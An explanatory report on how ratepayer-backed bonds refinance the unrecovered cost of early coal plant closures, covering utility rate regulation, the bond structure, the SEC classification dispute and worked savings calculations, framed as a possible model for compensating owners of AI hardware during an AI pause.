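# Ratepayer-backed bonds for early coal plant closure, and whether they could fund an AI pause

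## How utilities recover the cost of a power plant

A ratepayer-backed bond is a bond that an electric utility's customers, called ratepayers, repay through a dedicated charge on their bills. Several US states let utilities use these bonds to pay off coal plants that close early. The utility recovers the money it still has invested in the plant, and customers pay bond investors a low rate of interest instead of paying the utility a higher one. The bonds are also a possible model for an AI pause, meaning a halt to some or all frontier AI development, because a pause would leave the owners of AI chips and data centers with expensive equipment that they could not use as planned. How far the model applies to AI depends on how regulated utilities usually recover their costs, since the bonds replace that process.

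### The revenue formula

In most of the Southeast, the Midwest, the Plains and the West, one investor-owned company generates and delivers the electricity in its territory. Its customers cannot go elsewhere, so a state commission sets its prices. The commission starts from the revenue requirement, the amount that the company needs to collect in a year:

**revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × undepreciated balance)**

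Operating costs are fuel, labor, maintenance and administration, which customers reimburse without any profit to the utility. Depreciation is the yearly instalment by which customers pay back what the utility spent on plants and wires, usually in equal amounts over the expected life of the equipment. Taxes include the income tax on the utility's profit. The undepreciated balance is the part of the original cost that customers have not yet paid back through depreciation. Regulators call the company-wide balance, adjusted for items such as fuel stocks, the rate base. The allowed return is the yearly percentage that the utility may earn on the rate base, a blend of the interest it owes its lenders and the profit it makes for its shareholders.

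*Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (Michigan State University Institute of Public Utilities, 2017) gives the example of a utility with 460 of plant in service. Customers have paid off 148, and adjustments remove another 12, which leaves a balance of 300. Shareholders funded half of that and earn 10%, and lenders funded the other half and earn 8%. The allowed return is 9%, or 27 a year, of which 15 is profit and 12 is interest. Adding 37 of operating costs, 8 of depreciation and 14 of taxes gives a revenue requirement of 86, which the commission divides by expected sales to set a price. The 8 of depreciation also reduces the balance, so unless the utility invests in something new, it earns 9% on 292 the next year, and its profit shrinks a little every year after that.

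The shareholder return in the example is close to what commissions allow in practice. They authorized an average return on equity of 9.84% for electric utilities in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). A utility that manages its costs badly can earn less than its authorized return.

Profit comes only from the last term of the formula, so a utility earns more by owning more equipment and keeping it on the books. Economists call the resulting tendency to overinvest the Averch–Johnson effect, after a 1962 paper. It occurs when commissions allow shareholders a higher return than they need to keep their money in the company, which appears to be the normal case. *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) compared a large set of rate decisions with several benchmarks for the cost of capital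 and found allowed returns on equity well above them. A rise of one percentage point in the allowed return was associated with 2% to 4% more capital assets, and the paper estimated the excess cost to US consumers at an average of $7 billion a year.

### Why a costly coal plant may stay open

A problem arises when a plant becomes too expensive to run before customers have finished paying for it. *Harnessing Financial Tools to Transform the Electric Sector* (Varadarajan, Posner and Fisher, 2018), written for the Sierra Club, which campaigns for coal closures, analyzed a representative plant with an undepreciated balance of $433 million, 20 years left to run and an allowed return of 7.35% after tax. Each megawatt-hour cost customers $55 in the first year: $34 for fuel and upkeep, $9 for depreciation and $12 for the return. Wind power bought from an outside developer cost $20 per megawatt-hour.

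The $433 million is already spent, so the decision to close the plant should rest on its $34 running cost and the $20 price of wind power. On those figures, closing it saves $14 per megawatt-hour. An owner selling into a competitive market would close the plant and absorb the loss on the balance, because running it would only add further losses. A regulated utility's shareholders lose nothing from the high running cost, because customers reimburse the $34, and the utility keeps collecting the $12 for as long as the plant stays in the rate base. It earns nothing on the wind contract, which is an operating cost. Varadarajan and colleagues calculated that if the utility closed the plant, bought wind power and collected the balance over five years, the present value of its future earnings would fall from $3.30 to $1.45 per megawatt-hour.

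The utility could also lose the balance itself. Commissions generally allow an investment into the rate base only if it was prudent and the equipment is "used and useful" to customers, and a closed plant is not in use. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club argued in Power Magazine's *States Seek Financial Tools to Replace Coal with Clean Energy* that, for this reason, a utility protecting its shareholders may find it expedient to stick with coal even if it costs customers more.

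Evergy, which owned the Sibley coal plant in Missouri, estimated that keeping it open would require $54 million of capital spending in the short term and $28 million a year for operation and maintenance. The costs exceeded the benefits, according to the case text on Justia, and Evergy closed the plant in November 2018. In October 2019 the state commission considered making Evergy set aside the revenue it was still collecting for Sibley until a later ruling on whether customers or shareholders should have it. E&E News' *‘Fictional coal plant’ brawl unlikely to stop at Mo. line* reported that commissioners had signaled, by three to two, that they would side with customers. It also included a warning that the decision would discourage other coal closures in the state.

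In *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant (2024) estimate how much this kind of regulation slows closures. Between 2006 and 2018, owners closed 26.0% of coal capacity in states that had opened generation to competition and 17.2% in regulated states. The two groups of states also differ in other ways, so this gap alone is weak evidence of regulation's effect. The economists therefore built a model of regulated utilities in the eastern US, in which a coal plant counts toward the rate base partly according to how much the utility runs it, and fitted it to data from 2006 to 2017. They then simulated 30 years, starting with the utilities' 2006 fleets and using the low gas prices of 2018–20. In the simulation, the regulated utilities closed 53% of their coal capacity. A company that minimized costs closed about nine-tenths, 71% more than the regulated utilities,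 and immediately halved its coal generation.

Those percentages depend on how well the model captures what commissions do, which is hard to determine. The direction of the effect is more certain, since several outside groups have found regulated utilities running their own plants when buying power on the market was cheaper. In a result relevant to buyouts, Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that removing the reward for running coal in their model cut utilities' variable profits far below the baseline, and they warn that doing this without compensating the utilities could endanger reliable supply.

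Old plants can still have large balances, mainly because of later spending. *Depreciation and Early Plant Retirements* (Lehr and O'Boyle, 2018) explains that each major addition to a plant starts its own depreciation schedule. Most of what remained on Sibley's books came from pollution controls fitted in 1991 and 2009. In Power Magazine's *Understanding How Securitization Can Help with Power Plant Retirements*, Brad Viator of the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, gave the example of a plant financed over 40 years with perhaps 60% of its cost still owed after 30. A home mortgage works this way because the early payments are mostly interest, but with equal yearly depreciation the figure would be 25%.

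Sibley was typical in this. Utilities put major pollution controls on 77 gigawatts of regulated coal plants between 2010 and 2019, according to *Managing Coal Plant Retirements for an Orderly Transition to Decarbonization*, an analysis from about 2021 by Celebi, Graves and colleagues at the consultancy Brattle. One common type, which removes nitrogen oxides, cost around $492 per kilowatt, or nearly $250 million for a 500-megawatt unit. Brattle estimated the unrecovered investment in US coal plants at more than $100 billion.

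Studies disagree on whether coal costs more than its replacement. The think tank Energy Innovation found that 99% of existing US coal plants cost more to run than local wind or solar would cost to build and run in their place. A report described in The Coal Hub's *US coal fleet cheaper than renewable replacement, report argues* concluded that the fleet as a whole is cheaper than renewables and that replacing it would weaken winter reliability. The comparison depends on the plant, the price of gas and what is needed to replace its power on a still winter evening. Utilities also have reasons to keep coal plants open that refinancing the plants' unrecovered balances would not address. EconoFact's *The Costs of Continuing Coal-Fired Power in the United States* (2026) lists rising demand from data centers, volatile gas prices and federal emergency orders that keep at least six coal plants running.

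### Four ways to treat the balance

When a plant closes early, someone has to pay the undepreciated balance. The table lists the options and their first-year cost to customers for the $433 million plant. Keeping the plant open costs $55 per megawatt-hour. Varadarajan and colleagues calculated the $68 figure; the other figures combine the same components and include the same $20 wind contract after the plant closes.

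| Treatment | Who pays the balance, and when | Does the utility keep earning a return? | First-year cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for shareholders | Shareholders, at once | No | $20 |
| Accelerated depreciation over five years | Customers, before the plant closes | Yes, on a fast-shrinking balance | $82 |
| Regulatory asset over 20 years | Customers, after the plant closes | Usually, for 20 years | $41 |
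| Regulatory asset over five years | Customers, after the plant closes | Usually, for five years | $68 |
| Securitization | Customers, over the life of the bonds | No; it gets the balance back at once | $20 plus the bond payment |

**A loss for shareholders**, which regulators call a disallowance, costs customers the least in the first year. Consumer advocates can also make a decent case that it is fair. Shareholders earn more than lenders because they bear more risk, including the risk of early closure, so customers who pay the full balance pay for that risk twice. Utilities answer that they invested in good faith and that the commission approved the spending. A disallowance also leaves the utility owing its lenders without the revenue to pay them. Its credit rating may suffer, which raises the cost of later projects, and it becomes less willing to propose another early closure. Lehr and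 O'Boyle note that regulators more typically consider disallowance when management has made errors.

**Accelerated depreciation** moves the remaining instalments into the years before closure. Chris Hansen, a Colorado legislator who sponsored a bill on the bonds, told Utility Dive in 2019 that utilities prefer it because they get the full value of the asset. It also puts the cost on the people who use the plant's power. The Washington State Legislature required it by statute, telling regulators to have coal plants fully depreciated by the end of 2025. Customers owe the return for fewer years, so they pay less in total, but they pay it much sooner. In the example, depreciation rises from $9 to $36 per megawatt-hour while customers are still paying $34 to run the plant. Few commissioners want to explain such an increase, even if the cost then drops to $20.

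**A regulatory asset** is a closed plant's remaining cost, kept on the utility's books as though it were still equipment. Customers keep paying it down and usually keep paying the return. If they do so over the original 20 years, the first-year cost falls from $55 to $41 and the utility keeps its earnings, but customers pay a profit on a plant that no longer exists. Lehr and O'Boyle point out that the main risk left to shareholders is that regulators change their minds, which arguably justifies a lower return than a working plant earns. Utilities take this risk seriously because a commission cannot bind its successors for 20 years. Varadarajan and colleagues report that utilities generally do not request, and regulators generally do not approve, recovery periods longer than five to seven years. Over five years, the first-year cost is $68, and customers pay more for closing an uneconomic plant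 than for keeping it.

**Securitization** deals with the broken-promise problem by putting the promise in state law instead of leaving it to the commission. Investors buy bonds, and the utility receives the proceeds and takes the balance off its books. Customers repay the bonds over a long period through a charge that later commissions cannot cancel, so investors accept a low interest rate. Customers pay this interest instead of the $12 return in the example.

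Under this arrangement, shareholders recover their capital but lose the profit they expected on it, so a utility's interest in the bonds depends heavily on whether it can reinvest the money. The Rocky Mountain Institute, a clean-energy research group, modeled this tradeoff for three Duke Energy coal units in North Carolina, and NC Energy Regulatory Process' *Securitization for Generation Asset Retirement* (2020) summarizes the results. For the Mayo plant, bonds combined with reinvestment gave the utility earnings of up to $600–800 million, compared with up to $800–1,100 million with a regulatory asset. For the Roxboro 3 unit, earnings were about the same either way. The institute presented these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Viator, speaking for the industry, warned that a utility that securitized and closed many plants could find it much harder to raise capital afterward.

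The bonds are meant to enable a trade between a utility and its customers. The utility gets its money back at once, without the risk that a future commission will refuse to let it collect, but gives up the return it would have earned by waiting. Customers pay an unavoidable charge for a plant that no longer serves them, in return for a lower financing cost and the plant's closure.

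## How the bonds work, from the regulator's order to the customer's bill

States first made this kind of trade in the 1990s, when they opened their power markets to competition. Utilities had built plants on the understanding that customers would repay the full cost. Once customers could buy from cheaper generators, the market price might never cover that cost, and the shortfall became known as a stranded cost. Legislatures let utilities recover it by selling bonds that all customers would repay, including those who switched to another supplier. California's 1997 bonds also financed a 10% rate cut, according to *Utility Securitization to the Rescue?* (2021, updated 2023), a set of slides by Fichera, the head of Saber Partners, which advises on these bonds.

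Later laws extended the bonds to pollution controls, storm and wildfire damage, a closed nuclear plant, bills that went unpaid during the pandemic and, eventually, coal plants. SFA's *Rate Reduction Bonds* (2023), a research note from the structured finance industry's association, describes deals from 2023, including one by an Indiana utility to recover the cost of retiring two coal plants and one by a Texas public agency to raise $3.5 billion for natural gas that had soared in price during a winter storm. Saber Partners' *Clearing up the Confusion* (2024) reports that issuers have sold about $84 billion of these bonds since 1997. Stranded costs account for almost half of that, and four coal deals account for $1.4 billion, or less than 2%. Most of what investors know about how the bonds perform therefore comes from other uses.

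### From the statute to the bond sale

The process starts with a state statute because a commission cannot bind its successors. The statute lets the commission issue an order that no later commission can revoke, creates a new kind of property for the issuing company to own, and commits the state not to interfere. It also limits which costs the bonds may cover. The New Mexico Legislature's *Energy Transition Act* (2019), as introduced, let the bonds cover the undepreciated balance of a coal plant, plus capped amounts for cleaning up the plant and its mine and for severance pay and job training. Customers would have at most 25 years to repay.

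The utility then applies to the commission. Under the New Mexico bill, it had to estimate the costs and the resulting charge, propose a formula for adjusting the charge and identify the issuing company. It also had to attach a memorandum from a securities firm showing that the bonds met the published criteria for a AAA rating, the highest that rating agencies give. The utility therefore has to design the bonds with that rating in mind from the beginning. It would have trouble getting the memorandum if, for example, large industrial customers could escape the charge.

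If the commission approves, it issues the financing order, which authorizes the bonds, sets up the charge and creates the legal right to collect it. Commissions differ in how much they can change at this stage. The New Mexico bill required the commission to approve any application that met the statute's requirements, normally within six months, and treated a missed deadline as approval. Florida and North Carolina let their commissions add any condition they consider appropriate, Fichera notes, while a 2021 proposal in Missouri allowed only conditions the statute authorized. This difference matters more than in an ordinary rate case because the commission cannot correct a bad financing order the following year.

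The order creates an unusual asset, the right to bill a utility's customers, collect the money and adjust the charge until the bonds are repaid. This right exists before customers have used the electricity on which they will pay the charge. The utility sells the right to the issuing company, a subsidiary it creates for the purpose. The issuing company needs very little money of its own; the New Mexico bill required shareholder capital of at least half a percent of the total.

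Lawyers structure the transfer as a "true sale", meaning the utility gives up ownership completely. If the utility kept the right and pledged it as collateral for a loan, a bankruptcy court might treat it as the utility's property and delay payments while other creditors pursued their claims. After a true sale, the right belongs to a different company, so the utility's creditors have no claim on it, and the charge continues even if another company takes over the wires.

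The issuing company sells the bonds to investors and uses the proceeds to pay the utility for the right to collect the charge. Insurers, which like to hold bonds for decades, have been major buyers, along with money managers such as BlackRock and Pimco, according to Insurance Journal's *Intensifying Storms Are Fueling a Record $17 Billion Bond Barrage* (2022). The utility is not liable for the debt, so if the charge failed to cover the bond payments, bondholders could not demand the difference from the utility.

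This leaves a weak point at the bond sale. The utility and its bankers negotiate the interest rate, but customers pay it, so the utility has little reason to bargain hard. New Mexico's bill addressed this by requiring "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the lowest charge. Florida's commission went further in 2016, when Duke Energy Florida sold $1.3 billion of bonds for its closed nuclear plant. The commission wrote a lowest-cost objective into the financing order and formed a joint team with the utility to oversee the sale. Fichera reports that the bonds sold at a lower interest premium than comparable deals in other states. His firm makes its living from this kind of oversight, so he has a stake in the comparison.

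### Collecting the charge

After the bonds are sold, the utility collects the securitization charge through a separate line on each customer's bill and passes the money to a trustee, which pays the bondholders.

The charge is non-bypassable, so a factory that switches to a cheaper power supplier still owes it, because its electricity still arrives over the utility's wires. Without this rule, the customers with the most bargaining power would leave first, and the rest would have to repay their share. Stranded-cost bonds could not have worked without it, since the 1990s reforms were meant to let customers change suppliers.

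Non-bypassability does not stop people from using less electricity. The true-up deals with that. Every six months in a typical deal, the utility compares what it has collected with what the bonds require, makes a new forecast of sales and resets the charge. The calculation is a formula that the commission has already approved:

**charge = (bond payments due + any earlier shortfall − any earlier surplus) ÷ expected sales**

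Suppose a utility has issued about $390 million of bonds at 4.5% over 20 years, which requires payments of roughly $15 million every six months. It expects to sell 5 million megawatt-hours each period, so it sets the charge at $3 per megawatt-hour. Then a large factory closes, and sales drop by 10%.

| Six-month period | Amount to collect | Expected sales (MWh) | Charge per MWh | Actual sales (MWh) | Amount collected |
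|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $15.0 million | 5.0 million | $3.00 | 4.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Second | $16.5 million | 4.5 million | $3.67 | 4.5 million | $16.5 million |
| Third | $15.0 million | 4.5 million | $3.33 | 4.5 million | $15.0 million |

In the first period the charge raises $1.5 million too little. The issuing company can cover the gap from its own small capital, so the bondholders still receive their $15 million. In the second period the remaining customers must cover both the shortfall and the regular payment, so the charge rises by 22%. It then settles at $3.33, 11% above where it started, because the same debt is spread over fewer megawatt-hours. A household whose consumption never changed pays more in every later period. The same formula would lower everyone else's charge if a new data center bought a lot of electricity.

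Customers therefore jointly carry the risk that sales will fall. Under ordinary regulation, shareholders bear part of that risk, because a commission sets prices from expected sales, and if sales fall short the utility may earn less than planned until its next rate case. With the bonds, shareholders have already received their money. Bondholders would lose money only if sales fell so far that no increase in the charge could make up the difference.

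### The state pledge and the AAA rating

The protections described so far guard bondholders against the utility's bankruptcy, customers switching suppliers, and falling sales. They would be worth much less if politicians could cancel the charge once it became unpopular.

Two rules protect bondholders from later changes to the charge. The first, irrevocability, binds the commission. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Colorado Energy Impact Bond Act* (2020), the commission may not "reduce, impair, postpone, or terminate" the charge after it issues a financing order, and the order stays in force even if the utility goes bankrupt. The commission can approve a refinancing, for example to take advantage of lower interest rates, but only on terms that respect the promises in the original bonds. The legislature could still repeal the statute, so the second rule, the state pledge, binds the state.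 In a separate section, the state promises bondholders that it will not reduce the charge or permit any action that impairs their property, except through the true-up, until they are paid in full.

The pledge is part of the bond contract, so a state that broke it could be sued under the clause of the US Constitution that bars states from impairing contracts. Dave Goodson, an investor at Voya who had bought such bonds, told Bloomberg in a story carried by Insurance Journal that a state "would have to break contract law" to stop the payments. The promise is very strong but not absolute, because courts have occasionally allowed states to alter contracts for an urgent public purpose.

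Under the same section of Colorado's statute, the bonds are not state debt, the state's taxing power does not back them, and bondholders cannot ask for a tax to repay them. This appeals to legislators because they can offer utilities cheap financing without using the state's own borrowing capacity. It also means that state backing cannot explain why rating agencies rate the bonds much higher than the utility behind them.

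The bonds can earn high credit ratings mostly because nearly everyone in the territory has to buy electricity over the utility's wires, and the charge rises to whatever level the bonds require. The state supports the bonds with its power to regulate prices instead of its power to tax. Rating agencies examine whether the statute, the order and the pledge are legally sound, and whether customers could afford the charge under bad conditions. Fitch, one of the three main agencies, said in its 2017 criteria, quoted by Fichera, that a charge above 20% of the customer's bill over a long period was generally inconsistent with a AAA rating. In the example above, if electricity cost customers $150 per megawatt-hour in all, the charge would have to rise more than tenfold to reach that level, which would require sales to fall by over 90%.

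That margin is comfortable for a single coal plant. It shrinks when a state uses the bonds repeatedly, because the charges add up on the same bill. It would shrink further for an asset that was large compared with the customers' total spending.

The combination has earned these bonds AAA ratings. By Fichera's count, only two US corporations, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft, had that rating in 2023. In May 2025, state officials who support the bonds, including two governors and the heads of four state commissions, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. They said the bonds had kept the highest rating through financial crises and utility bankruptcies, without the extra protections that investors demand in most securitizations, such as a junior class of bonds that absorbs losses first. NASUCA (2025), the national association of state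 consumer advocates, published the letter.

### Corporate bonds or asset-backed securities

The officials wrote because investors had started asking for more interest on the bonds, which the officials blamed on a change in how bond indexes classified them. Many funds buy mainly what is in the index they follow. Index providers used to group ratepayer-backed bonds with corporate bonds, a very large market with many buyers of long-dated debt. In June 2022 Bloomberg began to move them to asset-backed securities, which are largely pools of consumer debts such as car loans and credit card balances. The officials said Bloomberg did not explain the decision.

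The California utility PG&E sold bonds both before and after the change. NASUCA's *Utility Recovery Bond Classification Resolution* (2024) cites Wall Street Journal figures for both sales. In May 2022, PG&E paid about 1.60 percentage points more than the US Treasury, while Johnson & Johnson's AAA bonds paid 0.88 points more. In July, PG&E paid 1.95 points more, and Johnson & Johnson's bonds paid 0.69 points more. The gap between the two companies had grown by 0.54 points, which amounts to about $400 million of extra interest on the $3.9 billion that PG&E borrowed in July for an average of nearly 19 years.

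The total for all such bonds is much harder to establish. In their letter of May 2025, the officials put it at more than $3 billion in extra interest on registered bonds sold between 2022 and 2024, citing the Wall Street Journal. Fichera calculates a similar $3.3 billion for 29 deals from 2021 to mid-2023 by comparing the interest on each with that on highly rated corporate bonds. But about $0.7 billion of his total comes from 11 deals that went to market before the June 2022 change, so the new label can hardly have caused that part. His total also adds up interest over the whole life of the bonds, and in present value his figures come to about $1.6 billion.

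Comparing the periods before and after the change gives a smaller number. In Saber's 2024 slides, bonds with a final maturity of about 20 years or more paid an average of 0.26 percentage points more than AAA corporate bonds before June 2022, and 0.70 more afterward. Saber puts the cost of the difference at $75 million per deal, which is roughly $0.5 billion for the seven later deals on its list. Weighting the deals by size and length raises the total to about $0.9 billion, because PG&E's July 2022 sale was the largest and most expensive. The list leaves out shorter bonds and several kinds of offering, so the full cost could be higher.

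Even this comparison may overstate the label's effect. Utilities sold a record amount of these bonds in 2022, while the market was falling, and PG&E alone sought $7.5 billion from investors in little more than two months. With so much new supply, buyers would probably have demanded more interest under any label. The premium has since come down, although the label has not changed. In July 2024 PG&E paid 0.47 percentage points more than AAA corporate bonds, down from 0.68 just before Bloomberg reclassified the bonds. Duke Energy Progress paid a premium of 0.24 points in 2021 and 0.35 in 2024. The reclassification has plausibly cost customers hundreds of millions of dollars, but the evidence that it cost them $3 billion is much weaker.

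In July 2024, SEC staff published guidance that classed the bonds as asset-backed. The staff revised the guidance in May 2025 but kept that conclusion. Under the revised guidance, issuers must register the bonds on the form for asset-backed securities. Those that use one issuing company for several separate bond sales, a structure known as a series trust, should also avoid telling investors that their bonds are not asset-backed.

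Kentucky Power's financing order required it to sell its bonds as corporate debt, so the utility had to ask its commission to amend the order. The commission amended it in April 2025. Apparently, an irrevocable order can still change before the bonds are issued if the utility asks.

The legal argument depends on the definition of an asset-backed security. Federal rules contain two definitions, one from 2004 and a broader one from a 2010 statute. Both require payments to come mainly from financial assets that turn into cash on their own over a limited time, as a car loan does when the borrower repays it. The SEC first explained how it thinks the bonds meet this requirement in a concept release published in the Federal Register (2025). Agencies use concept releases to ask for public views before deciding whether to propose a rule. The SEC considers the right to collect the charge to be such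 an asset because the financing order fixes how much money the charge will raise and by when. Investors rely on that right, not on the utility's performance, and would still be paid if the utility went bankrupt.

The state officials replied in NASUCA's *Public Utility Revenue Bonds* (2025) that an electricity customer, unlike someone with a car loan, owes nothing until the utility delivers power. A car buyer owes the full debt from the first day, whatever happens to the lender. If a catastrophe or a new technology ended demand for the utility's service, no one would have to pay the rest of the bonds. Repayment also depends on somebody running the grid and resetting the charge twice a year, which makes the bonds look more like ordinary company debt. According to Saber's slides, accountants and the tax authorities also treat them as the utility's debt.

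Both sides describe the bonds accurately. Regulators wrote the definitions with loans in mind, and a charge on future sales fits them loosely. The officials' argument does highlight the bonds' one serious weakness, which is that they depend on customers continuing to buy electricity, though nobody in the dispute suggests that customers will soon stop.

The history does not settle the matter either. In 1997 SEC staff wrote that the bonds were "much more analogous to a normal corporate debt offering". In a 2007 letter, the staff accepted that the bonds of two issuing companies fell outside the 2004 definition, but the SEC now cites that letter as the start of its practice of steering series trusts toward the asset-backed reporting rules. The SEC says the issuers asked for this, while the officials say this is false and that the staff insisted on it. In 2014 the SEC exempted the bonds from some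 rules for asset-backed securities, and it regards the exemptions as proof that the rules would otherwise have applied. The officials answer that market participants asked for the exemptions only as a precaution.

Utilities have not united behind the governors. *Utility Recovery Bond Players Argue They're Not ABS* (Ivey, 2025) reported that issuers wanted corporate treatment. But their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, has asked the SEC to keep the status quo, according to *Utility group EEI backs recovery bond reclassification that drives up electric bills* (Sturgis, 2026), an article for a watchdog group that is often critical of utilities. The state officials had suggested that utilities might put up with the asset-backed label because they pass the interest on to their customers, and because a long argument with the SEC could delay a sale while market rates rise.

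The concept release leaves the outcome open, but its main suggestion would not help the governors. In it, the SEC asks whether to align the 2004 definition with the broader one from 2010. Lawyers at Hunton, a firm active in these deals, wrote in the National Law Review that aligning them would confirm that series trusts belong under the asset-backed rules. The meetings in the SEC's comment file, which run to March 2026, were with mortgage, securities-industry and municipal-finance groups. The municipal groups have a stake because many local governments also repay bonds from charges on future service. The agency's web page for the release, SEC's *Concept Release* (2025), still described the changes as under consideration when it was last updated on July 31, 2026. No proposed rule appears to have followed by early December.

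The officials would prefer a faster route, in which the SEC's staff withdraws its guidance. The staff can ease its treatment of a type of bond without waiting for a new rule, as it did in August for bonds that finance data centers (Almazora, 2026, *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*).

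## Where the savings come from, worked through with numbers

Suppose a utility closes a coal plant with an undepreciated balance of $500 million, which it has 15 years left to collect. Its allowed return on that balance is 9%, including the income tax that customers pay on its profit. It could instead sell ratepayer-backed bonds at 5%.

These round figures are close to real ones. *Georgia Power and the Golden Securitization Opportunity*, from RMI (formerly the Rocky Mountain Institute), puts the usual return at 8% to 10%. In February 2026, the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy sold storm-repair bonds that included portions paying 4.48% and 4.86%.

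### Declining payments and level payments

Under ordinary recovery, customers repay an equal slice of the balance each year and also pay the return on whatever they still owe:

**payment in a given year = (original balance ÷ years) + (allowed return × balance still owed)**

In the first year, customers pay $33.3 million of depreciation plus $45 million of return, or $78.3 million. The balance falls by $33.3 million a year, which lowers the return by $3 million a year, so the last payment is $36.3 million. Over 15 years, customers pay $860 million, of which $360 million is return.

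Customers repay the bonds in equal instalments, as with a mortgage:

**yearly payment = amount borrowed × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)**

Here *i* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of yearly payments. The amount borrowed times *i* is the first year's interest, $25 million. Dividing it by the term in parentheses, 0.519 in this case, raises the payment just enough to clear the debt with the final instalment. Customers pay $48.2 million a year and $723 million in all. (Real bonds usually pay twice a year, which changes the figures slightly.)

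| Payment ($ million) | Ordinary recovery at 9% | 15-year bond at 5% | 15-year bond at 6% | 25-year bond at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 78.3 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Year 8 | 57.3 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Year 15 | 36.3 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Each of years 16–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.5 |
| Total | 860 | 723 | 772 | 887 |

The 15-year bond at 5% lowers the first year's cost by $30 million, with $20 million coming from the lower rate and $10 million from repaying the debt more slowly at first. Customers still owe the $10 million, and the delay adds $23 million of interest over the life of the bond. From year 12 onward, they pay more each year than they would have under ordinary recovery. The saving averages $9 million a year, so a utility that advertised the first-year figure would be quoting more than three times the average.

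### Why 5% is cheaper than 9%

The lower rate comes mostly from replacing shareholders' money with debt, and only a little from the AAA rating. Suppose lenders fund half of the $500 million at 5%, and shareholders fund the other half and earn 9.75%. If the income tax rate is 25%, the utility must collect 13% on the shareholders' half to leave them with 9.75%. The average of 5% and 13% is the 9% in the example.

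In the first year, customers therefore pay $12.5 million to lenders, $24.4 million to shareholders and $8.1 million in taxes. With the bonds, they pay only $25 million of interest on top of the principal. Lenders charge 5% in both cases, so the whole $20 million saving comes from replacing shareholders' money with borrowed money, which requires a lower return and generates no taxable profit.

Saber Partners' *Utility Recovery Bond (URB) Market Update* (2025) gives a similar breakdown for a 25-year case in which debt and shareholders' money each fund half of the balance. Removing the shareholders' return produces 55% of the present-value saving, and removing income tax 33%. Level payments account for 9%, and a lower interest rate on debt for only 2%. The rating still matters because, without the legal protections behind it, investors would not lend the full amount at a low rate with almost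 no shareholders' money to absorb losses.

The tax saving is also partly a transfer, because the government collects less tax on this investment. It may recover some of that money if shareholders earn taxable profits elsewhere.

### The effect of the interest rate and the term

If the bond's interest rate were 6% instead of 5%, customers would pay $51.5 million a year, which adds up to about $50 million more over 15 years than they would pay at 5%. That increase is more than a third of the total saving, so the interest rate set at the bond sale deserves close attention.

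Lengthening the bond has a larger effect on yearly bills. Over 25 years at 5%, the yearly payment drops to $35.5 million, which is less than customers would pay under ordinary recovery in any of the first 15 years. They save $328 million over those 15 years, then pay $355 million over the next decade, when they would owe nothing under ordinary recovery. In total, the longer bond costs them $27 million more than ordinary recovery at a 9% return.

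Some supporters of the bonds acknowledge this problem. The Energy Consumer's Bulletin, a New England advocacy blog, wrote in a debate over financing energy-efficiency programs that a longer repayment period could raise bills in the long run. Fichera observes that utilities have sold much longer-term bonds since 2021 than before, and considers these longer bonds more expensive for customers.

A 25-year bond would probably also pay more than 5%. Sutherland (2022), in *How to Evaluate the Pricing of Ratepayer-Backed Bonds*, reports that Duke Energy Florida's 2016 nuclear-plant bonds paid 1.20% on the portion with an average life of two years, 2.54% at ten years and 3.11% at nearly 19 years. If the 25-year bond in the example paid 5.5%, customers would owe $37.3 million a year and $932 million in all.

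Older estimates need adjusting for changes in interest rates. In 2018, when the bonds could pay less than 4%, Varadarajan and colleagues estimated that every $100 million of coal plant refinanced would avoid around $60 million of capital costs on average. With a 3.5% bond, a 10% return and 20 years left on the plant, refinancing $100 million would save about $54 million in present value, discounted at 3.5%. The same calculation with the example's inputs, discounted at its 5% bond rate, gives about $25 million.

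### How the discount rate changes the verdict

Adding up payments treats a dollar in year 25 as equal to a dollar today. Most people would rather pay later, since they could invest the money or pay off other debts in the meantime. Present value allows for this by shrinking each payment according to how far away it is:

**present value of a payment = payment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years from now**

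At a 9% discount rate, a dollar due in one year is worth 92 cents today, and one due in 25 years is worth 12 cents. The table shows the present value of ordinary recovery minus the present value of each 5% bond.

| Discount rate | Saving from the 15-year bond | Saving from the 25-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (simple totals) | $137 million | −$27 million |
| 3% | $129 million | $86 million |
| 5% | $123 million | $123 million |
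| 7% | $117 million | $143 million |
| 9% | $112 million | $152 million |

At a 5% discount rate, both bonds have a present value of $500 million, however long they last, because discounting a loan's payments at the loan's own interest rate always gives the amount borrowed. Ordinary recovery has a present value of $623 million at the same discount rate, because customers pay 9% on the balance, four percentage points more than the discount rate, for as long as they owe it.

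Discounted at 9%, the payments under ordinary recovery are worth exactly $500 million, for the same reason. Payments on the 15-year bond are worth $388 million, and those on the 25-year bond $348 million. The calculation assumes that delaying payment is worth 9% a year to customers and that they can borrow at 5%, so every extra year of borrowing seems to make them richer. By this logic, the best bond would be one whose principal is never repaid, with customers paying $25 million of interest a year forever and supposedly saving $222 million.

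At a 3% discount rate, the ranking reverses. Customers still pay 5% a year to delay repayment, but the delay is worth only 3% a year to them, so they do better to clear the debt sooner.

The right discount rate depends on what customers could do with the money. A household paying 20% on a credit card benefits from lower bills now, even if it owes more later, but a household with spare savings earning 4% does not. Commissions often use the utility's cost of capital, which is the return its investors require and has no direct connection to either household. Using that rate also tends to make long bonds look better than they are.

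The Missouri Public Service Commission faced this choice in 2024 over Rush Island, a coal plant that the utility Ameren Missouri was closing after losing a federal pollution case. The state's consumer advocate, the Office of the Public Counsel, supported discount rates from 4% to 6.82%. The commission chose 6.82%, Ameren's average cost of capital, because it had used that measure in earlier cases. Its staff found that the bonds saved money at both 4% and 6.82%. That is unsurprising, because the staff compared 15-year bonds with ordinary recovery over the same 15 years. In the example above, changing the discount rate from 0% to 9% changes the saving by $25 million for the 15-year bond and by $179 million for the 25-year bond. The discount rate therefore matters mainly when the bonds last longer than the recovery they replace.

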